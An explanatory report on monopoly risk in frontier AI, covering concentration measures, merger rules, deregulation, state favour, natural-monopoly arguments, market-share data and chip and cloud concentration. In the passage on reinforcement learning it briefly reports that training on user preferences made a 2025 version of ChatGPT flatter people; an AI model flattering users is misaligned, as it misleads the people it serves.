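# Monopoly risk in frontier AI: deregulation, state favour for a few firms, and the record of industrial policy

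## What monopoly, deregulation and industrial policy mean here

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. There are only a few, and several governments now support some of them with money, contracts and other help, while loosening or postponing the rules that apply to them. If a state backs a few AI firms and relaxes their rules, does it end up with a monopoly, and who then holds the firms to account?

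In late 2026 the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies. Meta and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, compete with them, as do Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, which publishes open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). All of them depend on a supply chain with several layers. Specialised chips fill data centres, whose owners rent out computing power as cloud services. Developers use that power and large stocks of data to train models, which reach the public through applications such as chatbots and coding tools. Many firms can compete at one layer while the next is nearly closed to newcomers. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, lists separate competition risks for each layer.

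People disagree about where this leads. Some expect state support to keep today's leading firms dominant. Others see a market in which leaders change often and prices fall, and they doubt that governments could stop this if they tried. Still others accept that the market may narrow but don't see this as bad, because a few strong firms might be easier to supervise or might serve a country better in a strategic contest. These groups often use the same words for different things, so this section defines the terms first.

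### Market power, monopoly and contestability

A firm has market power to the extent that it can hold its prices above, or its quality below, what competition would allow. The definition includes quality because many AI services are free to use. A chatbot company whose users could not easily switch could keep the price at zero and still give them slower answers or weaker privacy.

A monopoly, in the strict sense, is a market with one seller. Competition lawyers use the word more loosely, for a firm with a large and lasting hold on a market that rivals cannot easily weaken. An oligopoly is a market with a few large sellers, each of which watches what the others do. They may compete hard for customers or settle into high prices without signing an agreement, so customers can fare well or badly under an oligopoly. Economists also speak of a natural monopoly, where one firm can supply a market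 more cheaply than two or more could. This kind of monopoly depends on costs and needs no help from a government.

Contestability is how easily new or smaller firms can enter a market and take customers from the leaders. The OECD brief argues that whether AI markets stay contestable matters more than whether they are concentrated today. It names three conditions for contestability: gatekeeping is limited, so that no firm controls an input or outlet that everyone else needs; customers can switch suppliers easily; and the leaders do not shut rivals out. For example, two markets might each have three model developers. In one, a newcomer can rent chips at the going rate and a customer can change supplier in an afternoon. In the other, the three incumbents have bought up the chips for years ahead and their customers have built whole workflows around one product. The firms in the second market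 have far more power over their customers, even though the number of firms is the same.

Market power is hard to observe directly. The textbook method compares a firm's price with its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, explains that this works badly for digital goods because their marginal costs are low or zero, and nobody has found a workable way to include the fixed cost of developing a product that keeps changing. A developer may spend billions on a model and a fraction of a cent on each answer. Almost any price would look like a monopolist's when compared with that marginal cost, even if the company is losing money.

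Competition authorities therefore rely heavily on market shares. The International Competition Network's *Topics on Assessment of Dominance in Digital Markets* (2024), a paper from a worldwide association of such authorities, describes shares as "indirect proof of market power" and pairs them with a study of the barriers that keep firms from entering or expanding. The pairing is sensible because a share shows how many customers a firm has, and the barriers help explain whether it could keep them after a price rise.

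### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index runs from near 0, in a market of many small firms, to 10,000, where one firm has the whole market (100² = 10,000). Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when the number of firms falls or their sizes become more unequal. Four equal firms give 2,500. Four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, an example from the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, give 2,600. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 3,000.

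The table starts from that last market and changes it in two ways.

| Imaginary market | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 |
| C and D merge | 40 | 30 | 30 | – | 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400 |
| A grows, nobody merges | 55 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 3,025 + 625 + 225 + 25 = 3,900 |

The merger of the two smallest firms adds 400 points to the index. If the merging firms have shares a and b, the index loses a² + b² and gains (a + b)², so it rises by 2ab, which here is 2 × 20 × 10.

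American enforcers attach consequences to these numbers. Two agencies share merger review, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and in December 2023 they issued joint Merger Guidelines. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the part that deals with concentration, the agencies presume a merger unlawful in either of two cases:

- the HHI after the merger is above 1,800 and the merger raised it by more than 100 points;
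- the merged firm has a share above 30 per cent and the merger raised the HHI by more than 100 points.

Firms C and D fall within the first case, with an HHI of 3,400 and a rise of 400. They fall just outside the second, since their joint share is exactly 30 per cent. The firms may rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures lie above the thresholds. Five equal firms give an HHI of 2,000 and six give 1,667, so a market with five equal competitors is already "highly concentrated" under the 1,800 threshold.

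These thresholds still apply. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, told staff in a February 2025 memo that the agency would keep using the 2023 guidelines until it adopted any revisions. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide updated in July 2026, reports that the guidelines continue to shape merger review. The agencies first used the 1,800 and 100 figures in 1982, raised them in 2010 and restored them in 2023.

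The last row of the table matters most for AI policy because state favour can concentrate a market without triggering merger review. Firm A has grown without buying another firm, perhaps because it built a better model, or perhaps because a government gave it a large contract and cheap electricity. Either way, the HHI has risen by 900 points, more than twice the effect of the merger. The main American merger statute, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, covers acquisitions, so it does not apply here. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolisation and attempts to monopolise, but a firm that grows through government support has not obviously done either.

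### Why a snapshot of shares can mislead

These calculations depend on knowing each firm's market share, and it is doubtful that anyone knows the shares for AI models. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) considers four possible measures, which are turnover, the volume of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and produce), downloads, and web traffic. Companies deploy models in so many ways that comparable data covering the whole market are difficult to find. An open-weight developer might lead on downloads and have almost no turnover. A firm that sells coding agents to a few hundred businesses might process enormous numbers of tokens but have very little web traffic. An analyst could therefore make either firm look dominant or negligible by choosing a different measure.

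Thomas argues that where no complete measure exists, the usual steps of an antitrust inquiry (defining the market, calculating shares and assessing power) merge into a single analysis of how competition works. This seems right, but a judgement about effects takes longer to reach than a number and is easier to dispute.

A second difficulty is that market shares can change quickly. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, their introduction to a collection on measuring digital competition, point out that products change every few months, so today's share may be a poor predictor of next year's. Hovenkamp adds that shares can shift abruptly where services are free, switching is easy and people use several services side by side. Among Americans who pay for AI services, for example, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition in Generative AI* that the major providers keep only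 20 to 45 per cent of their customers from one year to the next. The HHI does not capture this movement. If firms A and D in the table traded places within a year, so that the smallest firm now had 40 per cent and the old leader 10, the index would still be 3,000.

Hovenkamp wants courts to require higher market shares in digital markets than elsewhere, ask whether those shares last, and look for other evidence that ties them to market power. Testing whether shares last is awkward because an enforcer has to wait to find out, and customers may become harder to win back in the meantime. The OECD brief describes the same dilemma, in which acting early may hamper innovation and acting late may allow concentration to become entrenched.

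Another option is to measure more things. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki 2026, Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University) proposes a dashboard of six indices: market power, innovation, the entry and growth of new firms, mobility (how far firms change places in the market), customers' switching between suppliers, and access to the most important inputs. The weight on each index varies by technology and over time. The dashboard could distinguish markets that look identical on the HHI. The market where A and D trade places would score high on mobility, while a market with three developers that compete hard but all depend on one chip supplier would raise concern about access to inputs.

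However, someone has to choose the weights, and an official who wants to protect a favoured firm could choose ones that suit it. The old thresholds are crude, but two companies with reliable share data can work out before they sign a deal whether it would exceed them. For AI, Aoki's list is probably best used as a check on the HHI. A high HHI is a reason to look at entry, switching and inputs, but it settles little by itself.

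### Two kinds of deregulation

Deregulation means removing, weakening or blocking rules. In AI the word covers two very different bodies of law.

Product rules govern what AI products may do and what their makers owe the public: tests before release, reports of accidents, limits on certain uses, and liability for harm. A government can repeal or delay such rules, or block them through preemption, where a national law or order overrides state or local law. Competition rules govern how firms treat rivals and customers. They include merger control, the law against monopolisation, and the ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A government can relax these by raising thresholds, bringing fewer cases, or granting an antitrust exemption, a law that lets competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid.

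Lifting product rules and relaxing merger control may affect the number of competitors in opposite ways. Product rules cost money to follow, and that cost may burden a start-up more than a giant, so lifting them could in principle bring in new firms. Relaxed merger control mainly lets existing firms combine. A company may also want more of one kind of rule and less of the other. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask Washington for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to AI development.

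Competition rules can also loosen without a change to their main text, and the procedure around the 2023 guidelines has become lighter while the guidelines remain in place. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down a rule that made merging firms submit much more information, and Chambers reports that firms have used the older, less burdensome filing since 19 March. That change came from a judge rather than a government plan to help business. The Department of Justice's new option for narrower document demands in merger investigations is more clearly a choice. *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, by Paul Weiss lawyers in Law360, reads it as a commercially friendly departure from the previous administration. The European Commission, by contrast, is rewriting its merger guidelines. The draft gives a central place to efficiencies, meaning the savings or improvements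 a merger might bring. *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, by Slaughter and May lawyers in Law360, calls this a recalibration and not a revolution.

### Support for a sector and support for a firm

Industrial policy is government action meant to shift production towards chosen industries, technologies or firms. Some of it supports a whole sector. For example, the OECD brief recommends making data, computing power and skills easier to access and removing investment barriers for small and medium-sized firms. A public computing centre open to any qualified laboratory helps both the leader and newcomers, and may well help newcomers more.

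Other industrial policy favours particular firms. The state buys shares in one company, signs an exclusive contract with it, or approves land and power lines for its data centre alone. A national champion is a firm that a government favours in this way so that it can lead at home or abroad.

In practice, the line between the two is blurred. A tax credit for data centres may be formally open to every company, but if it requires an investment of at least ten billion dollars, only a handful will ever claim it. A useful test is whether a rival that did the same thing would get the same help, and whether any rival realistically could do it. The state can also favour firms at no cost to the treasury. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients after the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division left, predicted that the department's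 leaders and even the White House would be closely involved in high-profile merger decisions. If politicians decide which mergers go through, merger control becomes a way to pick firms, and deregulation becomes harder to distinguish from industrial policy.

### From state favour to weaker accountability

The fear of monopoly is that state favour and lighter rules lead to fewer competitors, and that fewer competitors lead to weaker accountability. Either claim could be true without the other.

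The first link works through money and expectations. Public help gives the chosen firms cheaper capital, earlier access to chips or a guaranteed customer, which makes investors reluctant to fund anyone else. Some rivals close, some sell to a leader under relaxed merger rules, and some never start. This link may not hold if the help goes to challengers, if the favoured firm wastes it, or if private investment is so large that public money hardly matters. If building frontier models is so expensive that the market would have narrowed anyway, a count of surviving firms doesn't show the government's effect. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with the market that would have existed without the favour, which nobody can observe.

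Firms do not automatically gain market power when they have fewer competitors. Three firms may have very little of it if others can easily enter and leave the market. The risk of market power grows if policies that reduce the number of firms also make entry harder, for instance when a state reserves scarce electricity for the firm it favours.

Accountability means that a firm must answer for its conduct and face consequences when it behaves badly. Customers can enforce it by leaving, but only if there is a competitor to switch to. Regulators enforce it partly by comparing firms. When there are several developers, an official who is told that a safety test is impossible can ask why another company runs it. Governments enforce it by threatening penalties, but a government that depends on one supplier for its defence or public services will find it hard to make those threats credible. At worst,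 a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, which is known as regulatory capture. The counter-argument is that inspectors can watch two or three large firms more closely than fifty small ones.

Accountability can also weaken without a monopoly. A government that repeals its product rules gives up a means of control even if ten developers compete fiercely, and a government that owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to treat it leniently, whatever the company's market share.

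## Whether the cost of building frontier models leads to monopoly

The market for frontier AI models may be a natural monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and each answer costs very little. Nineteenth-century railways had a similar cost structure. If these costs lead to a monopoly in AI, government favour may only determine which firm holds it. Otherwise, a monopoly would need some other cause.

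### The condition for a natural monopoly

Write C(q) for the lowest cost at which a firm can produce the quantity q. A market that wants the quantity Q is a natural monopoly if, for every way of dividing Q between two firms,

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂), where q₁ + q₂ = Q.

Economists call costs with this property subadditive. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) applies the economist William Baumol's test to AI.

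In the simplest case, a firm has a fixed cost F and a constant cost c per unit, so producing q units costs C(q) = F + cq. One firm can produce the market's total output Q for F + cQ, while two firms would spend 2F + cQ to produce the same amount. On these assumptions, any fixed cost, however small, makes the market a natural monopoly in the strict sense. In practice, the importance of F depends on its size relative to customer spending.

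High fixed costs and low running costs do not always lead to monopoly. Goldstein and Salib name airlines and power plants as industries with such costs that have supported several firms. They also imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls in the world. Once demand outgrows that factory, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. An AI developer with no spare chips to answer more queries is in much the same position as the full factory.

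The condition concerns only cost, but it leads to monopoly through pricing. Two firms with identical products and spare capacity will undercut each other until the price falls to marginal cost, c. Neither then recovers its fixed cost, F, so one of them leaves, or the second never builds a model.

### How long a leader has to recover its outlay

In this invented example, a leading firm spends $1 billion to train a model. Each query costs it 0.2 cents to answer, it charges 0.6 cents, and customers send 50 billion queries a month. It earns 0.4 cents per query, or $200 million a month before training costs. Six months after the launch, a follower releases an equally good model that cost $100 million to train. The two firms cut their prices to 0.2 cents, and the leader earns nothing more from its model.

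If p is the price and T is the number of months before the follower arrives, the leader breaks even when (p − c) × q × T is at least F. In this example, the leader needs five months to break even and has six before the follower arrives. The table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time, with money in millions of dollars.

| Case | Training cost | Monthly earnings | Months alone | Earned in that time | Gain or loss |
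|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 200 | 6 | 1,200 | +200 |
| Follower needs 3 months | 1,000 | 200 | 3 | 600 | −400 |
| Follower needs 12 months | 1,000 | 200 | 12 | 2,400 | +1,400 |
| Training cost triples | 3,000 | 200 | 6 | 1,200 | −1,800 |
| Training cost and market both triple | 3,000 | 600 | 6 | 3,600 | +600 |

The market in the first row is a natural monopoly by the formal test, since the follower spent $100 million to duplicate something that already existed. Customers still benefit from the duplication because they save $200 million a month once prices fall, although most of that is money the leader would otherwise have kept.

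In the first row, too, only one developer at the frontier could recover its costs. If two firms each spent $1,000 million and launched on the same day, they would have at most $1,200 million to share, even if they avoided a price war. A market can thus have one leader at a time and still have cheap models below the frontier.

The follower suffers too, because at a price of 0.2 cents it never earns back its $100 million. A firm that foresaw this would stay out unless it had another reason to enter. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains that Meta, for example, could give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising, and that as a latecomer it had no other way to become relevant. Other followers sell something slightly different from the leader's product, so they compete less on price.

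### The case for concentration

Korinek, an economist, and Vipra, a researcher in science and technology studies, divide a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost for running it. This cost structure produces economies of scale, because training costs the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. It also produces economies of scope, because one model can correct prose, find errors in code and plan a holiday. Its developer can spread the training cost over many industries, while a specialist firm has to recover its costs in one.

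The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made a similar argument in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, Narechania concludes that such applications "seem computationally subadditive". The paper conceded that software's fixed costs were small beside those of a power plant and a grid, a position that is harder to defend now that there are billion-dollar training runs. In 2024 Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman developed the case further and called for early intervention, including utility-style rules and public options.

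Fixed costs have also been growing quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier systems grew by a factor of about 4.1 each year over 15 years, and developers' spending on it by a factor of about 3.1. In a market of a given size, rising fixed costs reduce the number of firms that can survive, as in the fourth row of the table. Korinek and Vipra suspect that recognising this helped push three smaller developers, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, into deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024. But the market was also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

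Korinek and Vipra fear tipping more, where a market with many competitors suddenly settles on one or two. Markets for digital platforms such as social networks tipped after 2000. Many firms entered and competed at a loss for years, until the losses became unbearable and the survivors began to collect monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra list four causes: economies of scale and scope, network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join), data feedback, and customer inertia. Network effects are weak for AI models, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Data feedback may be stronger, because the developer of a popular product can use its many conversations to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users.

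AI developers can build on a lead in a way that the platforms could not, by using a better model to write code and run experiments for the next one. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the lead widens with each generation. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and competitors never catch up. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. Unlike ordinary economies of scale, it can take effect before the developer has sold anything.

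### The reply from fast followers

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, accept that a frontier model is expensive but argue that a nearly equal one soon becomes cheap. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls as methods improve. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that this cost halves every eight months. Doubling performance also takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a developer that accepts slightly lower performance can save a great deal.

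Suppose performance grows with the tenth root of computing power, so that doubling performance takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much computing power. A model with 90 per cent of the leader's performance then needs 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the leader's computing power. Six months of better methods also cut the cost of building any given model to about 59 per cent of what it was. Together, these two effects let a follower reach 90 per cent of the leader's performance six months later for about a fifth of the leader's cost. Matching the leader's model after six months would still take 59 per cent of the cost, so the argument is stronger for followers that only come close to the leader.

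The essay's main example compares GPT-4, which cost OpenAI more than $100 million, with DeepSeek's V3, a better model that cost just over $5 million to train. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and V3 about 21 months later, in late 2024. At one halving every eight months, the cost should have fallen to around $16 million in that time. Accounting may explain part of the remaining gap, since critics point out that the $5 million excludes the research that led to the final training run. Goldstein and Salib respond that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now reproduce a V3-level model for the lower sum. That is a fair response for V3, but a firm that wants to match the next model will have to pay for the next round of research.

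Goldstein and Salib also compare fixed costs with demand. Training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion, and answering users' queries perhaps costs $5 billion a year, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. They don't think a market with those proportions shuts anyone out. But one training run is only part of the fixed cost. In a footnote, they attribute frontier developers' heavy losses to research, development and growth, and research is also a fixed cost, because a firm must pay for it once however many customers it has.

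Their answer on data feedback is more convincing. Until late 2024 developers improved models mainly by training them on more human text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. Progress depends on engineers who can build good problems and virtual environments, and the essay calls user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm, and in 2025 it helped make a version of ChatGPT flatter people. Korinek and Vipra had already doubted that user data was the main source of improvement, so the two sides are closer here than their titles suggest. But building environments costs money, and a large developer can spread that expense over more customers, so reinforcement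 learning may increase the advantage of a large budget even though it reduces the advantage of having many users.

The last part of the reply is a defence of a little market power. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, showed that firms innovate most when competition is strong enough to push them but weak enough to let them profit. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to this point, because the leader earns high profits for a few months before followers compete them away, and it then has to invent something new. They therefore advise governments to do nothing for now about market power in AI models. In the worked example, the range in which this works is narrow, since the leader gains 20 per cent on its outlay if the follower needs six months to catch up and loses 40 per cent if it needs three.

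### Unreleased models, copying and rising costs

Fast followers catch up with the models that the public can use, which may not be a developer's strongest. If a developer keeps its strongest model to itself for six months before selling it, a rival that matches the public version three months after release is nine months behind. Meanwhile, the developer's own researchers have been using the model, which is how the intelligence feedback loop would start. A developer can also offer a model only to chosen customers. The OECD brief warns that such selective access could favour large incumbents in cloud services, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance.

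A developer that holds a model back gives up the revenue from selling it. The leader in the example would lose $200 million for every month of delay. Secrecy is profitable only if the hidden model speeds up research enough to be worth more than that, or if a few privileged customers pay enough to cover the loss. Goldstein and Salib's argument still holds for models on sale, but it offers little reassurance about a developer that keeps its best models off the market.

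Restrictions on copying are a milder threat. Contracts, technical barriers or laws could make it harder for followers to use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Neither of the two mechanisms above depends on distillation, so followers could still catch up without it, though they might take longer. In the table, the leader's gain rises from $200 million to $1,400 million when it has 12 months alone instead of six. Copying might account for some of the unexplained part of DeepSeek's saving, but the training figures alone are not enough to tell.

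According to Korinek and Vipra, most laboratories shared their research on model design fairly freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then stopped. After this turn to secrecy, open-weight models became faster at catching up with closed ones. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured how long the best open-weight model took to match the best closed one on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The average fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025.

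Rising costs are the strongest objection to the reply. A follower that always pays a fifth of what the leader pays has a cost advantage, but its own costs rise with the leader's. If the leader spends $1 billion, then $3 billion, then $9 billion, the follower must spend $200 million, then $600 million, then $1.8 billion. Fewer firms can raise $1.8 billion than $200 million. Whether this shuts followers out of the market depends on demand, as the last two rows of the table show.

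### What the market data show

Korinek and Vipra's own paper gives reason to be wary of confident forecasts. They wrote in the first version, in September 2023, that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that users rated above the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough.

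According to OECD figures based on prices and test results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. A quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period. The number of developers at what the OECD calls the AI economic frontier, meaning those that offer the best quality available at some price, rose from two to eight in three years. Developers usually stay at this frontier for only a few months.

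A developer can reach this frontier without leading technically, because a cheap, modest model qualifies if no better model sells at its price. The eight developers may therefore not all be competing for the most demanding customers, and the OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. Its counts are good evidence that firms have entered the market, but weaker evidence of competition among the most capable models.

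Usage data help with the second point. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon. OpenRouter's users lean towards start-ups and programming, so the authors warn against treating its market shares as those of the whole industry.

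Leadership on OpenRouter changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. The number of developers with a model on the platform almost doubled that year, from 43 to 85. But nearly all the newcomers published open-weight models, and the number of developers with closed models had stayed at ten since April. This fits the worked example, in which there is room for many followers but few leaders.

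Open-weight models were also about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones with equal benchmark scores, because any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Prices of open-weight models changed often, but closed models mostly kept their launch price. Closed developers seem to compete more by releasing new models at old prices than by cutting prices. OpenAI is a partial exception. According to Goldstein and Salib, it charged $10 per million input tokens for its best public model in January 2025 and $1.25 for a better one in August.

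Customers can stay loyal to a developer even when the leading model changes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and drew hardly any customers from other developers. Concentration was also higher within particular uses than on the platform as a whole. Demirer and colleagues calculated an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation.

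The Azure data, which run from July 2023 to June 2025, track individual firms. The share that used more than one model in a month grew from about 25 to about 50 per cent, but most of those firms still sent over 90 per cent of their requests to a single model. This suggests that firms settle on one model for most of their work. The data are little evidence of whether firms are loyal to one supplier, or of how hard they would find it to leave. Azure's main closed models in that period came from OpenAI, so a firm that moved from one OpenAI model to another counts as a user of two models, and anything a firm bought from Anthropic elsewhere does not appear.

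Nagle and Yue looked for more direct evidence that customers are reluctant to switch. Their data come from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and cover, by their estimate, just under one per cent of the market. Open-weight models reached about 90 per cent of the closed models' score on GPQA for about 16 per cent of the price, yet they accounted for only a fifth of the tokens and four per cent of the revenue. Many customers used a closed model even when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimate that if all of these customers had switched, buyers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

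That total is a rough extrapolation from a small platform, and Nagle also has a post at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. The pattern itself is harder to dismiss. The paper offers several possible explanations, including switching costs, trust in a brand and unease about foreign models, but cannot separate them. Closed models may also be better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, in which case customers are paying for quality. If switching is costly, a leader keeps earning after a rival catches up, which makes frontier models easier to finance but also gives the leader market power.

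### Shares of spending in late 2026

The most recent broad figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending that the venture capital firm published on 3 November. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which does best in these figures. The table shows each developer's share of business spending on API access, the connection through which a business's software calls a model. The last two rows are calculated from the others by subtraction and squaring.

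| Share of business API spending, per cent | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 31 |
| Google | 21 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 12 | 5 |
| HHI of the three named firms alone | 2,770 | 4,067 |

If the figures are right, this part of the market became much more concentrated in a year, and it was already far above the 1,800 points at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. Open-weight models rose from 11 to 19 per cent of usage but stayed at four per cent of spending. Korinek and Vipra found a different leader at the end of 2023, when OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. That estimate covers a broader market, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI's dominant share clearly did not protect it from a rival founded by its former employees.

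On 30 November 2026 Google's models drew more spending on OpenRouter than Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) puts Google at 51.5 per cent of the two companies' combined spending, a gain of more than ten points in one week, and links it to the release of Gemini 4 Neon. A narrow lead on one platform is thin evidence about the industry, but the one-week gain shows how fast spending can shift where developers can change models in a few minutes. Large companies with contracts and staff built around one supplier probably move more slowly, and they count for more in Menlo's survey.

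The ranking changes again when usage is counted in tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, and that they had been ahead for 30 weeks. In early December, open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, held the top three places in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Open-weight models therefore compete at very large volume, but they have so far taken little of the money that pays for frontier research.

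### What low prices prove while developers lose money

Falling prices are good evidence that no firm can now charge whatever it likes for an ordinary model. A firm that tried would lose customers to a competitor's model that was almost as good and far cheaper. The evidence is weaker for the hardest tasks, because firms behind the leaders may have nothing comparable to sell.

A lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, use far more tokens than a person in a chat window. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), agents sent 79 per cent of the tokens on the company's platform by November 2026. EconoTimes reports that the average price of a paid token there fell by 83 per cent between early January and mid-November, while total spending rose 7.6-fold. Part of that fall may come from customers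 choosing cheaper models rather than from price cuts.

The theory of natural monopoly also predicts low prices in the years before a monopoly forms. Rivals with high fixed costs push prices down towards running costs, none of them recovers its fixed costs, and the weaker ones leave the market. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra reported that leading developers barely covered the cost of answering queries, and that some may have charged less than that. They add that below-cost pricing is hard to establish in a young industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand. Either way, customers cannot infer from low prices how many suppliers will remain in five years.

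Recent revenue figures make a shake-out look less certain than it did then. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI rose more than fivefold in a year, from $33 billion to $177 billion, while the cost of training had historically tripled each year. By that crude comparison, the market has recently grown faster than its fixed costs. Menlo also calculates that each dollar spent on developing models now brings in $1.70 of revenue, but this includes revenue from AI products of all kinds and is not the developers' profit. If running the models costs more than 70 cents of each $1.70 (about 41 per cent), the industry as a whole still loses money.

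Developers have meanwhile made commitments that assume much higher sales. In November 2026, EconoTimes put Anthropic's future commitments for computing power at $900.9 billion. If demand keeps growing, commitments this large could support several frontier developers. If it slows, firms will still owe the money, and some will have to merge or close. Prices after that will be better evidence of market power than today's prices. If the survivors raise prices for work that open-weight models can also do, followers ought to win those customers within months. If followers don't win them, the early low prices will have been a step toward market power, as they were for the platforms.

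## How control of chips, cloud and distribution affects competition

A developer can build an excellent model and still fail because it can't get enough chips, or because phones and office software come with another company's assistant. A handful of firms control the supply of chips and these distribution channels. Several of them also sell models, which gives them a reason to disadvantage rival developers.

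### Who makes, owns and rents the chips

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. TSMC does not sell AI models, so it has little reason to favour one developer over another, but chip designers compete for its limited capacity.

Nvidia is far ahead of other chip designers. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) puts its share of AI chips between 80 and 92 per cent, depending on the segment. The top figure is for PC graphics cards in early 2025, so the paper's estimate of 80 to 90 per cent of training chips is the better guide. Even that may overstate Nvidia's share of all the computing power in use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the TPU chips that Google designs for itself are equivalent to almost 4 million of Nvidia's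 H100 chips. That is about a fifth of the world total, which was about 20 million at the end of 2025, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei reduce Nvidia's share further.

Küsters and Kullas put Amazon's share of the world cloud market in mid-2025 at 30 per cent, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13. The squares of those shares add up to 1,469. If many small firms divide the rest, the HHI is below the American threshold of 1,800 and far below the figure for business spending on models. But these shares cover all cloud services, including ordinary websites and databases, and most small cloud companies own few AI chips.

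Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate converts every chip into H100 equivalents using its peak rated speed, which is only a rough guide to real performance, and it doesn't cover every owner. Chinese companies together owned just over five per cent, less than any of the largest American hyperscalers.

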